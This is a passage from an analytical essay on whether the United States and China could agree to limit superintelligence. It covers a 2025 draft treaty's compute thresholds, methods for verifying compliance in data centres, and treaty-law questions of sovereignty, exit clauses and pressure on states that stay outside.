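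The terms of the agreement also matter, because a freeze would preserve the American lead, while a higher ceiling would let China catch up. The United States might reasonably ask for a concession in return for a higher ceiling, and China might reasonably reply that it has no duty to stay behind.

In the post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (1 December 2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer ask what would happen to the gap between American and Chinese models if American companies slowed down. They divide China's progress into what it achieves with its own chips, data and researchers and what it gets from America, for example through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation. They focus on distillation because it may contribute a lot and is relatively easy to prevent. A follower can use distillation to draw nearly level with a stronger model, but it needs its own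 research to pull ahead. The United States could therefore slow down with less fear of being overtaken if China depends heavily on American models, but otherwise a seven-month pause might use up the whole American lead.

### Other reasons to doubt a shared interest

The gains from leading might also be gradual. Katzke and Futerman accept that a superintelligence would probably not give its builder a decisive advantage if abilities improved slowly, because other states could keep up or interfere in time. Losing would then be less frightening, and if winning were worth 8 and losing 5, with a risk of 0.5, a state would need only about 27% confidence in its rival's restraint. But a gradual race is also harder to stop, because each new model is a little more profitable and useful to the army than the last, and none is obviously the one that goes too far. A government that just wants economic growth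 from AI can also accept everything in *The Manhattan Trap* and keep developing it, since Katzke and Futerman criticise only a race for superintelligence.

China may not be racing to build superintelligence. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing in other ways, partly because of industry constraints and partly Beijing's priorities. If China mainly wants AI that is cheap and widely used, it would give up little by accepting a limit on superintelligence, and Americans who race for fear of losing to China may be competing mostly with one another. But if the main constraint is a shortage of chips, China could join the race once it has enough.

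The shared interest may not last, either. If researchers found a reliable way to control very capable AI, the risk would fall and a trust dilemma could turn back into a prisoner's dilemma. That would strain an agreement on restraint just as its purpose was being achieved. The situation would be more dangerous if one government wrongly believed it had found such a method.

All these games also treat a state as a single player, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta compete with one another as well as with Moonshot and DeepSeek. An American company that slows down may lose customers to another within weeks, whatever China does. This race is in one respect easier to stop than the one between states, because a government can order all its companies to slow down at once. Washington took only three days to act against Fable 5. That is partly why tilmanr and Schaeffer want American companies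 to slow down together even without a deal with China.

But companies also try to influence what their government believes. Officials who get most of their information about AI from people who expect to win the race may well come to think AI is safer than it is. In the worked example, a lobbyist would only have to lower Washington's estimate of the risk from 0.5 to 0.2 for it to race even if China were certain to hold back.

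## What would a limit on superintelligence require, and could it be checked?

Governments that wanted to hold back superintelligence would have to agree on what nobody may build and find a way to check that nobody was building it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give the fullest answer so far in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a complete draft treaty with commentary. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, whose leaders argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. They want a halt that could last for decades and admit that no government is ready for one.

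### The draft agreement of November 2025

The United States and China would run the agreement as the first two members of an Executive Council that could act only by consensus. Each could also veto the decisions of a technical body that did the daily work. Scher and colleagues chose the two leaders in AI partly because a small group can react faster when the technology changes. Other states, such as Brazil or India, could sign, and the council might later admit some of them, but it could amend the treaty without asking the rest.

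The draft forbids superintelligence outright and defines it as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test for that, or reliably predict before training a model what it will be able to do. In practice, the draft therefore limits training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications that chips perform. Engineers estimate the total by multiplying six by the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) the model uses for each word fragment and by the number of fragments it is trained on. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each fragment and was trained on 14.8 trillion fragments, so its training took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

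The limits are:

- Below 10²² operations, anyone may train a model without asking.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers need permission, and inspectors may monitor the training.
- Above 10²⁴, training is forbidden.
- Models that already exist when the treaty takes effect may receive at most 10²³ operations of further training.

The ceiling is deliberately low. By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models above it, including DeepSeek-V3. People could keep using those models, and the technical body could permit larger training runs for purposes it considered safe, such as medicine or self-driving cars.

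In the middle band, an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be on site and approve the training in writing. The developer would give the technical body supervised access to its code and data, and could use only methods on an approved list. These rules would affect countries far from the frontier. Training a large language model from scratch takes well over 10²² operations, so each team in South Korea's contest to build national models would need American and Chinese approval, and some of the models might be too big to allow at all.

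Within 120 days, each state would also have to house every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in declared facilities open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Large data centres could stay where they are, and private owners could keep their chips and run existing models on them. The draft exempts smaller clusters because 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴.

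A cap on compute would not work for long if researchers kept finding ways to train equally capable AI with less of it, so the draft also restricts research. It covers better training methods for general AI, ways to spread training over many sites, and improvements in the design and manufacture of AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, stays unrestricted. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but consider them unavoidable here. Restricting chip research would hurt the industries that give the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan some leverage over the two leaders.

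States that stayed outside could not buy AI chips, or the machines that make them, from members. They could still rent monitored computing power in member countries, unless the council stopped that too. Given credible evidence that any state was trying to build a superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its data centres. The other members would promise not to retaliate. A state that refused to sign could therefore still face the treaty's limits, which is in tension with the usual rule that treaties bind only those who join. Few states recognise Taiwan, so inspecting its chip factories would require a separate arrangement, like the one under which it already accepts nuclear inspections.

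### How inspectors would check

Inspectors would have to find existing chips, track new ones and establish what all of them are being used for. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds that they focus more on supervising chips in known facilities than on finding hidden ones. The methods also differ a good deal in what they reveal about the inspected country.

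| Method | What it can detect | What it reveals | Does it exist today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registers and sales records | Undeclared chips | How much compute a state has and who owns it, including its armed forces | Records exist, but no international register |
| Satellite images and electricity records | Large undeclared data centres | Where big sites are and how much power they use | Yes |
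| Cameras, power meters and network sensors | Forbidden training in known data centres | Capacity and working patterns, and possibly the work itself | Cameras do; much of the rest is at the pilot stage |
| Physical inspections | Hidden chips and tampering | A site's layout, equipment and security | Yes |
| Intelligence gathering | Almost any violation | Whatever the spies find | Yes |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Almost any violation, including forbidden research | Research plans and possibly trade secrets | Yes, with patchy legal protection |
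| Features built into chips | Where a chip is and what it is doing | Anything from a rough location to a full record of use | Basic versions do, but not ones that would withstand a capable state |

New chips are fairly easy to track because nearly all of them depend on TSMC, ASML and three makers of fast memory. Inspectors at a few plants could record each chip as it left. China's growing chip industry complicates this, and the draft would halt production at any plant that inspectors could not monitor.

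Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think better records would account for much of the remainder but leave roughly a million chips unexplained. An inspector who knows who owns a chip may still not know where it is. Epoch AI had located the data centres for only 15% of the total, though it looked only for the largest sites.

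Satellites can find big data centres without anyone's permission. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, a program for classifying satellite images recognised every data centre that drew more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. It missed all four smaller ones.

Once inspectors know where a data centre is, they can check how its chips have been used, a method that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls compute accounting. The operator declares every job the chips have run, inspectors rerun a sample, and both sides work out whether the unaccounted chip time would be enough for a forbidden training run. A data centre with 10,000 H100s provides 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. A training run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 280,000 chip-hours at a good working speed. If that were the limit, the operator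 would have to account for at least 96% of the month's chip-hours to rule out a breach.

The operator's own records are not enough to check compliance with a limit. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues suggest comparing them with readings from power meters and from devices that copy the traffic between chips. They found a plausible answer to every practical difficulty they identified, but many of the devices do not exist yet or have never been tested against a serious attempt to defeat them. Building and testing such equipment has begun on a small scale. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that the company is building a pilot system on a rack of Nvidia chips, and that the start-up Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team attacks the equipment and publishes the results, including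 the failures.

A cruder method would reveal much less to inspectors. Chips have to exchange far more data to train a model than to run a finished one. Inspectors could fit slow connections between groups of, say, 128 chips. The groups could still run models for users but could not efficiently join a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing equipment and no access to the operator's code.

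Physical inspections have the longest record. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) at Uppsala University has catalogued 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. Under the November 2025 draft, a state would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, with at most 20 such challenge inspections a year. But the Executive Council would have to approve each one by consensus, so China or the United States could block any inspection of itself. By contrast, the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues took as their model, lets an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. Baker and colleagues partly answer this problem by noting that other states can treat a refusal as a sign of guilt, as they do in nuclear inspections. The veto is still an odd gap, because the treaty is mainly meant to reassure these two countries about each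 other.

The United States and China would keep spying on each other in any case. The draft uses this by forbidding members to interfere with one another's satellites and other remote monitoring. It also requires the technical body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the US and Chinese governments. If France declared a computing cluster belonging to its defence ministry, both governments would get the details.

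Whistleblowers matter most for the research ban, because satellites and power meters can detect little when a few people are working on a new idea. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough to keep track of. American and Chinese officials would interview them, track their employers and place auditors in some organisations, while member countries would offer asylum to informants and their families. Governments could start on most of this fairly soon. How well it worked would depend on whether people talked, and an engineer in a Chinese military laboratory would risk far more by talking than one in California.

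Chips could also help report their own location and use. A chip can show roughly where it is by answering a signal from a server in a known place. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the answer comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, which reveals little more than its region. More ambitious designs would record the chip's work or let an outside authority switch it off. The draft would allow the Executive Council to disable chips remotely when it could not verify compliance. Governments that saw Washington cut off Fable 5 in June 2026 would be hard to persuade to install such a switch.

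Scher and colleagues expect chip features that could withstand a capable state to take another two to five years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that, across the field, the mechanisms best suited to a treaty mostly still need research, while those that work today are of limited use for one.

### Proving compliance without giving away secrets

AI companies guard their models, data and customers' messages, and armies guard nearly everything. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a system that would let inspectors check a data centre's work without seeing any of it:

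1. Devices on the cables into and out of the data centre compute a hash of everything that passes. A hash is a short string of characters that serves as a fingerprint: any change to the data changes it, and nobody can feasibly work back from it to the data.
2. The inspectors receive only the hashes, and the operator stores the data.
3. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the operator sends the matching data to a secure facility.
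4. Computers there repeat the work and test it against the rules. The inspectors learn the result but never see the data.

The inspectors would need to check only a small sample of the records. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of catching at least one, however much traffic the data centre handled. The design also splits the light in the optical cables, so the operator can see exactly what the inspectors receive. Neither side has to trust a processor made by the other.

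Nobody has built the device yet. Cankaya and colleagues think a demonstration version would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, which is very little by the standards of arms control. Even with a working device, inspectors would still have to monitor the building, set up the secure facility and find any undeclared data centres. AI computations also don't always give exactly the same result when repeated, which makes it harder to tell an accurate record from a false one.

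Other confidential methods are at a similar stage. Nvidia already sells chips with "confidential computing", which can run a test agreed on by both sides without revealing the model to the tester or the test to the model's owner. Scher and Thiergart doubt that present chips are secure enough for use between hostile states. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a low-tech safeguard: inspectors would visit only the largest clusters and check a few randomly chosen racks for signs of tampering.

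In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) doubts that any method can fully separate evidence of compliance from secret information. Even bare totals, collected over months, could show how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's data centres are, and future AI may extract more from the stored records than anyone can today. He wants the inspected state to be able to verify what the inspectors collected, what they kept and whom they told. This would limit leaks from inspections, but a rival could still combine whatever leaked with information from its spies.

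### Better algorithms, small sites and military data centres

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year. At that rate, a level that took 10²⁴ operations to reach in late 2025 would take about 10²² by early 2030, an amount anyone could use without permission. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone brought as much progress as about two ordinary years.

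The draft addresses this with the research ban and a power to lower the thresholds, but neither fully solves the problem. A research ban is harder to check than a cap on compute, and Scher and colleagues concede that a small project might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers. Lower thresholds would cover a growing amount of harmless work in universities and businesses.

The draft also assumes that the danger comes from training new models. In August 2025, when Scher and colleagues wrote that part of their commentary, existing models did not seem able to do much to bring superintelligence closer. Now that AI writes most of the code at the major AI companies, a data centre that only runs existing models could be doing a good deal of AI research, so the draft may already be too weak for its purpose. Scher and colleagues say that monitoring what a finished model is doing is much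 harder than detecting the training of a new one, and that controls on use would have to be more invasive.

Small sites are a more immediate problem. The draft regulates clusters of more than 16 H100s, but satellites reliably find only those of about 10,000 or more. To find clusters between those sizes, inspectors would depend on sales records, informants and help from local authorities. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could pass the forbidden threshold in 12 days. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a state could deliberately hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think one at the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

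Proponents reply that the search is hardest at the start. Once every new chip goes to a monitored site, hidden clusters can no longer grow, and most of their chips will last only a few years. Scher and colleagues would secure the largest clusters first, because they are the most dangerous and the easiest to find. They also expect that if people were frightened enough for such a treaty to be signed, many would be willing to report a secret project.

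A higher limit would be easier to check. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, Aguirre and Miotti have each proposed to ban training only above 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the draft's ceiling, and to license it above 10²⁵. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would need more than three years to reach 10²⁷, and one of 100,000 about four months, so inspectors would have time to notice. But far more capable models would be legal, and nobody knows at what scale they become dangerous. A government that prefers the lower ceiling for safety would have to accept inspectors in many more buildings.

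Military sites are the hardest to open to inspectors. Armies and intelligence agencies may own clusters well above 16 chips for purposes unrelated to superintelligence, and the draft offers them more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors. Scher and colleagues accept that other members may find this unfair. A 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles set a precedent for inspecting sites from outside. American and Soviet inspectors could weigh and sometimes x-ray vehicles leaving certain missile factories, but could not go in. From outside a data centre, however, its electricity use, heat and network traffic give only clues to what its chips are computing. If the technical body was not satisfied, the owner would have to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off, which the American and Chinese intelligence services seem very unlikely to accept.

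### How much certainty is enough?

In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Instrument readings were not always enough to distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors could also be spies. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, rather than figures from a seismologist. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors.

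Daley fears that AI talks could get stuck in a loop. A state that worries about spying restricts what inspectors may see, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents of the treaty use that doubt to demand stricter checks, and stricter checks increase the worry about spying. Better monitoring technology doesn't necessarily help, since it may also improve spying.

Checks probably don't need to be perfect, but they do need to catch cheating early. In the earlier example with a 20% risk of losing control, a 56% chance of early discovery was enough to make cheating a bad bet. Inspections alone could come too late, because a challenge inspection may take a day to begin, while a data centre with 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in under three hours. Large sites therefore need continuous monitoring, with inspections as a backup.

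Sceptics doubt that a treaty would bind both sides equally, even with good monitoring. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, predicts that China would sign an AI treaty intending to cheat, while the rule of law would hold American companies to it. It compares this with Germany after the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union in the Cold War. The asymmetry is real, because a secret American project would have to survive leaks to the press, lawsuits and questions in Congress, and a Chinese one would not. This is a strong argument against any treaty that relies on each government to police itself. Under the draft, each power would verify the other's compliance itself, so the argument has less force against the draft than against relying on whistleblowers.

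Whether the checks are ready depends on what an agreement would limit. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, concludes that many agreements seem verifiable without speculative new technology, some with existing hardware and others only after major investment. Scher and Thiergart say that most of the methods they studied need years of research, but that physical access can often replace the missing technology. An agreement signed next year would need foreign inspectors inside data centres, while one signed in five years might need only sealed devices and hashes. Waiting might therefore let states give up less sovereignty, but meanwhile chips would spread and the compute needed for a dangerous model would fall.

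Governments could shorten the wait by paying for the research now. In July 2026, staff at the leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", which they said the world lacks (Fortune, 2026). The American think tank IFP wants Washington to use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures. Experts from the two countries are already working together on verification. In November, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examined what such cooperation could and could not achieve.

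States could also begin with something easier to check than a ban. Daley's test case is an agreement to declare large training runs in advance and let the other side monitor them, with no cap on their size. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with joint declarations, then exchanging confidential annual reports on the location and capacity of data centres. States could also test monitoring equipment together before any treaty, as happened with the detection of nuclear explosions. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing the methods that the 1996 test ban later adopted. Daley thinks AI experts would have to work in far shorter cycles.

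## Does accepting an international limit give up sovereignty?

Allowing foreign inspectors into a country's data centres would reduce its government's freedom. Kratsios calls such arrangements a sacrifice of self-determination. Most international lawyers are less concerned about them, a view that dates back to a dispute over a cargo ship.

### The Wimbledon case

In the Treaty of Versailles, Germany promised to keep the Kiel Canal open to the ships of every country at peace with it. In March 1921, German officials turned away the British steamer Wimbledon, which was carrying 4,200 tons of munitions to Poland, because Germany was neutral in the war between Poland and Soviet Russia. Britain, France, Italy and Japan sued. Germany replied that a neutral country's right to stop weapons was an essential part of its sovereignty, and that it could not sign away this right in advance.

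In *Case of the S.S. "Wimbledon"* (1923), the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state that enters a treaty restricts how it may use its sovereign rights but does not abandon its sovereignty, because "the right of entering into international engagements is an attribute of State sovereignty". The United Nations' *Law of Treaties* (1952) repeated the principle and contrasted sovereign states with protected states, such as colonial protectorates, which usually could not make treaties. The protecting power made treaties on their behalf.

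The judges added that if a clause limiting sovereignty is unclear, courts should read it narrowly, though never against its plain words. Later courts have been less inclined to use this presumption. Where it applied, an AI treaty with a numerical cap on training would bind governments more reliably than one with a vague ban on "dangerous research", which a government could interpret in its own favour.

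The case is an odd example of free consent, because Germany had signed the Treaty of Versailles under threat of invasion. It also settles only the legal question. In Krasner's terms, a state that admits inspectors keeps its international legal sovereignty but gives up some of its Westphalian sovereignty. Hans Blix, a Swedish lawyer who later ran the International Atomic Energy Agency, saw no contradiction in this. *Who Killed Sovereignty* (Perez, 1996) quotes him as writing that treaty obligations express a state's sovereignty, and also that limits on its freedom of action "nibble at" that sovereignty.

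### What a state gets in return

The American lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes went further than the judges. In *The New Sovereignty* (1995), quoted in Raustiala's *Sovereignty and Multilateralism* (2000), they argued that even the most powerful states need help from others to achieve security or prosperity. For nearly every country, they thought, sovereignty now means being a member in good standing of the organisations and agreements that run international life, and a state that stays out remains free to act alone but loses its influence.

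This describes trade better than AI. A country that left the World Trade Organization (WTO) would risk its access to export markets, but a country that rejects limits on superintelligence today loses very little, because there is no established system that could exclude it. The November 2025 draft would change that by reserving AI chips for members, which would make membership valuable, but partly by making non-members worse off.

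*Sovereignty in World Ecopolitics* (Litfin, 1997) offers a more modest idea that seems more useful. It divides sovereignty into authority, control and legitimacy, and describes environmental treaties as "sovereignty bargains", in which states gain on some of these and lose on others. A country that signs a climate treaty gives up some authority over its own power stations and gains some control over how other countries' power stations affect its climate.

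What a country would give up and gain by accepting a limit on superintelligence depends on the country. Portugal would give up the right to build a system it has no means of building, and would get some assurance that no American or Chinese system will end its ability to govern. The United States would give up a system it might build. It would gain only if the agreement also held China back and American leaders doubted that they could control their own superintelligence. South Korea has national models, so the effect on it would depend largely on how capable a system the limit allowed.

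### Power that voters cannot get back

A bargain that suits a government may still leave its citizens with less say. *International Delegation and State Sovereignty* (Hathaway, 2008) describes American critics, sometimes called the New Sovereigntists, who object that international law moves decisions from elected legislatures to distant officials. One of them, the law professor John Yoo, complained that international organisations lack "American openness and accountability".

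Hathaway replies that this complaint mostly concerns delegation, in which states allow an international body to make decisions or take actions. States give up little or no sovereignty by joining a treaty that only records a promise. She thinks even delegation is often an exercise of sovereignty, because states agree to it and use it to achieve things they cannot achieve alone. She accepts that some tension remains.

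An AI treaty could hardly avoid delegation, because better training methods would make any fixed ceiling out of date within a few years and somebody would need the power to lower it. Raustiala worries most about bodies that can make new rules after states have joined, with little outside scrutiny. In 1998, for example, the WTO's appeal judges decided that a phrase about "exhaustible natural resources", written some fifty years earlier, covered sea turtles. Undoing a WTO ruling takes a consensus of governments, whereas a legislature that dislikes a domestic court's interpretation of a law can usually change the law.

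An AI agency would probably worry him on both counts. It would have to revise thresholds and lists of permitted methods quickly, and it would do much of its work in secret because its inspectors would handle military and commercial information. Its purpose might also change. Perez recalls that states founded the international whaling convention to manage whale hunting, but countries with little interest in whaling later joined and helped turn it against all commercial whaling. Similarly, an agency set up to prevent superintelligence might start restricting ordinary AI to protect jobs.

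States have nevertheless accepted some delegation of this kind. The members of the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, can tighten existing limits by a majority vote that also binds those who voted against. According to Finke, no member has ever left. Few voters care which chemical is in their refrigerator, which probably helps, but an AI limit could affect whole industries.

Raustiala suggests borrowing safeguards from domestic government, such as open procedures, judicial review and legislative oversight. An AI agency could publish each proposed threshold with its reasons and invite objections while keeping inspection data secret, and national parliaments could vote on major changes. These steps would slow the agency down and give the best-organised groups, which in AI are the companies, a chance to influence its decisions.

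### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear inspection is the best evidence of what governments will accept when they are frightened enough. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised never to make or acquire them, and agreed to let the International Atomic Energy Agency check that they don't divert material from civilian programmes to weapons. The treaty has about 190 members.

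States joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty partly because they feared nuclear war, as Finke says, but also for practical reasons. Sweden, which had studied building a bomb, gave up that option and gained a check on its neighbours. The treaty also promised members help with civilian nuclear power, and some, such as West Germany, already had American protection. These were sovereignty bargains in Litfin's sense, and quite good ones for a country that could not have won a nuclear arms race.

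The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gave five states much better terms than the rest. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, so the treaty let them keep their weapons and did not oblige them to accept inspections. They promised to negotiate towards disarmament, but more than half a century later they still have thousands of warheads. West Germany and Japan complained that inspectors might steal commercial secrets from their nuclear industries while American and British competitors escaped inspection. The United States and Britain then volunteered to open civilian plants to inspectors, which addressed part of the complaint but did not subject their weapons to inspection. India considered the treaty discriminatory and never joined. Neither did Pakistan or Israel, and all three are now thought to have nuclear weapons.

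By the standard of the Wimbledon case, the members kept their sovereignty because they consented. But the terms were unequal, which has made later improvements harder. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq, a member, had run a secret weapons programme while they were visiting its declared sites. The agency drew up a stricter inspection agreement in 1997, but each state had to accept it separately. Brazil has long refused, partly on the grounds that the nuclear powers have not disarmed. Asking each state to consent again respects its sovereignty but leaves gaps in inspection, and an AI agency might not have six years to draw up stricter rules.

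North Korea used its right to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty to win concessions. It joined in 1985 but, as Perez recounts, delayed its inspection agreement until 1992. When inspectors asked to see two suspect sites, it announced in March 1993 that it would leave, then suspended the notice just before it took effect. In 1994 the United States promised to arrange new reactors of a less dangerous type in return for a freeze on the existing ones, and agreed to postpone the disputed inspections. The deal collapsed, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

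An AI treaty modelled on the November 2025 draft would be fairer than the NPT in that American and Chinese sites would also be open to inspection, but less fair in that the United States and China would run it.

### How should a state be able to leave?

Finke studies how an AI agreement should end. He assumes a cap on training compute that China and the members of NATO have signed, and asks what should have to happen before they raise it. He judges possible conditions by four criteria, in this order of importance:

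1. Accuracy: the parties should raise the cap only if the danger has really fallen, even though AI companies will push for an early end.
2. Preservation of sovereignty: a government that changes its mind about AI should have a plausible way out.
3. Verifiability: everyone should be able to tell whether the condition holds.
4. Precedent: similar conditions should have worked in earlier treaties.

The ranking assumes that leaders take the danger very seriously. Less frightened governments would presumably give sovereignty more weight.

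Every option he considers for ending the cap has a weakness. An expiry date is easy to verify, but reaching it is no evidence that AI has become safer, and companies could spend the final year preparing to train as soon as the cap lapses. Progress in safety research would be a much more accurate test, but researchers do not agree on how much would be enough. A year without serious AI accidents would be weak evidence about the safety of the stronger systems that the cap had prevented, and someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an accident on purpose.

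Earlier treaties offer little help because none of those in Finke's survey specifies how its members would determine that the treaty had achieved its purpose. Their exit clauses mostly deal with a member that wants to leave before that point.

| Treaty | Notice a member must give | Who has used the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Two years, with no exit before the end of 1936 | Japan, after which the treaty lapsed for everyone |
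| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Three months, citing extraordinary events | North Korea, though many members dispute that it left lawfully |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Six months, citing extraordinary events | The United States, in order to build missile defences |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Three months, citing extraordinary events | Nobody |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer (1985) | One year, after the first four years | Nobody |
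| Paris Agreement on climate (2015) | One year, after the first three years | The United States, twice |

Finke proposes that the cap should last five years, while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing it. These would cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. The parties would have to agree to any conditions the organisation proposed, which partly answers the worry about unaccountable experts. He takes the idea from the ozone convention, whose members first agreed to do research and set binding limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Because AI develops much faster, he would apply the limits from the first day and leave only the conditions for relaxing them until later.

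If the parties could not agree after five years, they could extend the cap for two more or let it end. This seems to be the weak point, because an extension also needs agreement. A government that wanted to be free of the cap could reject every proposal and wait for it to end. Finke mentions a possible fix, letting a chosen group of members decide for everyone, but the states outside that group would then have given up much more sovereignty.

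He would also let a member leave early in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. He imagines that a country outside the agreement has just obtained enough chips to train a model at the limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. A member that gave notice then should be free to train again before the outsider is ready. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so the notice should be no longer than that. This period is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study. It may still be too long, because if spies took two months to find the building site, the outsider could finish two months before the member was free to train.

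The same clause would make China and the United States less sure of each other. In the earlier example with a 50% risk of losing control, a state had to be about 69% confident that its rival would hold back before it would do the same. Suppose it is 80% confident that the rival will comply while the treaty lasts, but sees a one in five chance that the rival will leave. Its overall confidence is then 64% (0.8 × 0.8), so it races. This overstates the harm, because a rival that leaves openly gives four months' warning, unlike one that cheats in secret. But an easy exit could still cause an agreement to fail when both sides wanted it.

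A treaty can omit an exit clause, as the United Nations Charter does. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a member of such a treaty generally cannot leave unless all the other members consent, the parties meant to allow it, or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. The convention also has a narrow exception for a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances, and Finke thinks an outsider about to overtake the members might qualify. If there were no such outsider, he would leave the exit clause out.

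A treaty with no exit clause would be risky with the United States and China. Neither would be likely to sign it, and no court could hold either of them to its promise. A government that felt trapped might cheat in secret, which is worse for everyone than an announced departure. But leaving an AI treaty could do far more damage than leaving most others. The United States left the Paris Agreement, rejoined and left again, and the agreement survived. If a state left an AI treaty and built a superintelligence that nobody could control, there would be no treaty left to rejoin. An exit clause therefore seems worth having, provided that inspectors stay and the cap applies until the last day of the notice period.

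### States that never agreed

Some states would never sign a treaty limiting superintelligence. *External Sovereignty and International Law* (Brand, 1994) explains the usual doctrine that a rule of international law binds only the states that have accepted it, in a treaty or as custom. A few rules, such as the bans on genocide and slavery, bind every state whether it agrees or not, but none of them forbids building a superintelligence.

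Members of an AI treaty could still lawfully pressure a state that stayed out. They could refuse to sell it chips, deny its officials visas or stop giving it aid, as long as this broke no other agreement with it, such as a trade deal. Scher and colleagues expect the combined influence of the United States and China to bring in nearly every other state, with economic sanctions for the most reluctant.

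The UN Charter forbids states from using force against each other except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation, and training an AI model is not an armed attack. Under the draft, members would promise not to retaliate for a strike on a dangerous data centre, but their promise cannot remove the rights of states that haven't joined. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, arguing that Iraq would use it to make nuclear weapons, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

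The Security Council could also impose a limit on everyone. In 2004 it required all states, including those that had never joined the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, to pass laws to keep such weapons from terrorists. The United States and China could seek a similar resolution on AI, though any other permanent member could veto it. Every UN member has agreed in the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions, so the limit would rest on a weak form of consent. Kumm (2016) argues in *Sovereignty and the Right to Be Left Alone* that concerns about imposed rules are especially strong when the Council makes them, because most states have no seat on it.

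If India refused to sign the treaty and the members cut off its chip supply until it gave in, its signature would probably still be valid. The Vienna Convention voids treaties that a state signs under an unlawful threat of force, but it does not mention economic pressure. Even so, the members could hardly claim to have respected India's sovereignty. Accepting a treaty limit is an exercise of sovereignty because the state chooses it, and the sanctions would be meant to make any other choice unbearable. If India held out and the members enforced the limit anyway, India would not have agreed to it at all.

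They would need a different justification, such as Kumm's. He argues that a state may do as it likes only where its choices do not raise questions of justice for people outside it. For example, a country might build a nuclear power station near a border, with safety standards that the neighbours consider dangerously low. He thinks that country has no right to settle the dispute alone, however democratic it is. A superintelligence that might escape control would put the whole world in the neighbours' position. Guzman, in *Against Consent*, similarly argues that states cannot solve the world's greatest problems while they insist so heavily on consent. Both are arguing for what the law ought to be, and most governments would reject their view if it were used against them.

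Kumm's argument also creates a problem for the United States and China. He wants properly designed international institutions to settle such disputes, and a council of the two countries that have done most to create the danger would not qualify. American and Chinese companies already expose Indians to a risk that India never agreed to. A coalition that used Kumm's argument to justify pressure on India would have to stop its own dangerous projects first and give India a say in setting the limit.

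## Does building national AI capacity make joint restraint harder?

The AI capacity a country like India has already built partly determines how hard it would be to bring that country into an agreement. A state with no large data centres would give up little by accepting a limit on superintelligence, and inspectors would have few buildings to visit there, but a state that has spent billions on AI has more to lose. Many governments are now spending on that scale, so pursuing AI sovereignty could slowly make restraint harder to agree on.

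### Where the chips are and who owns them

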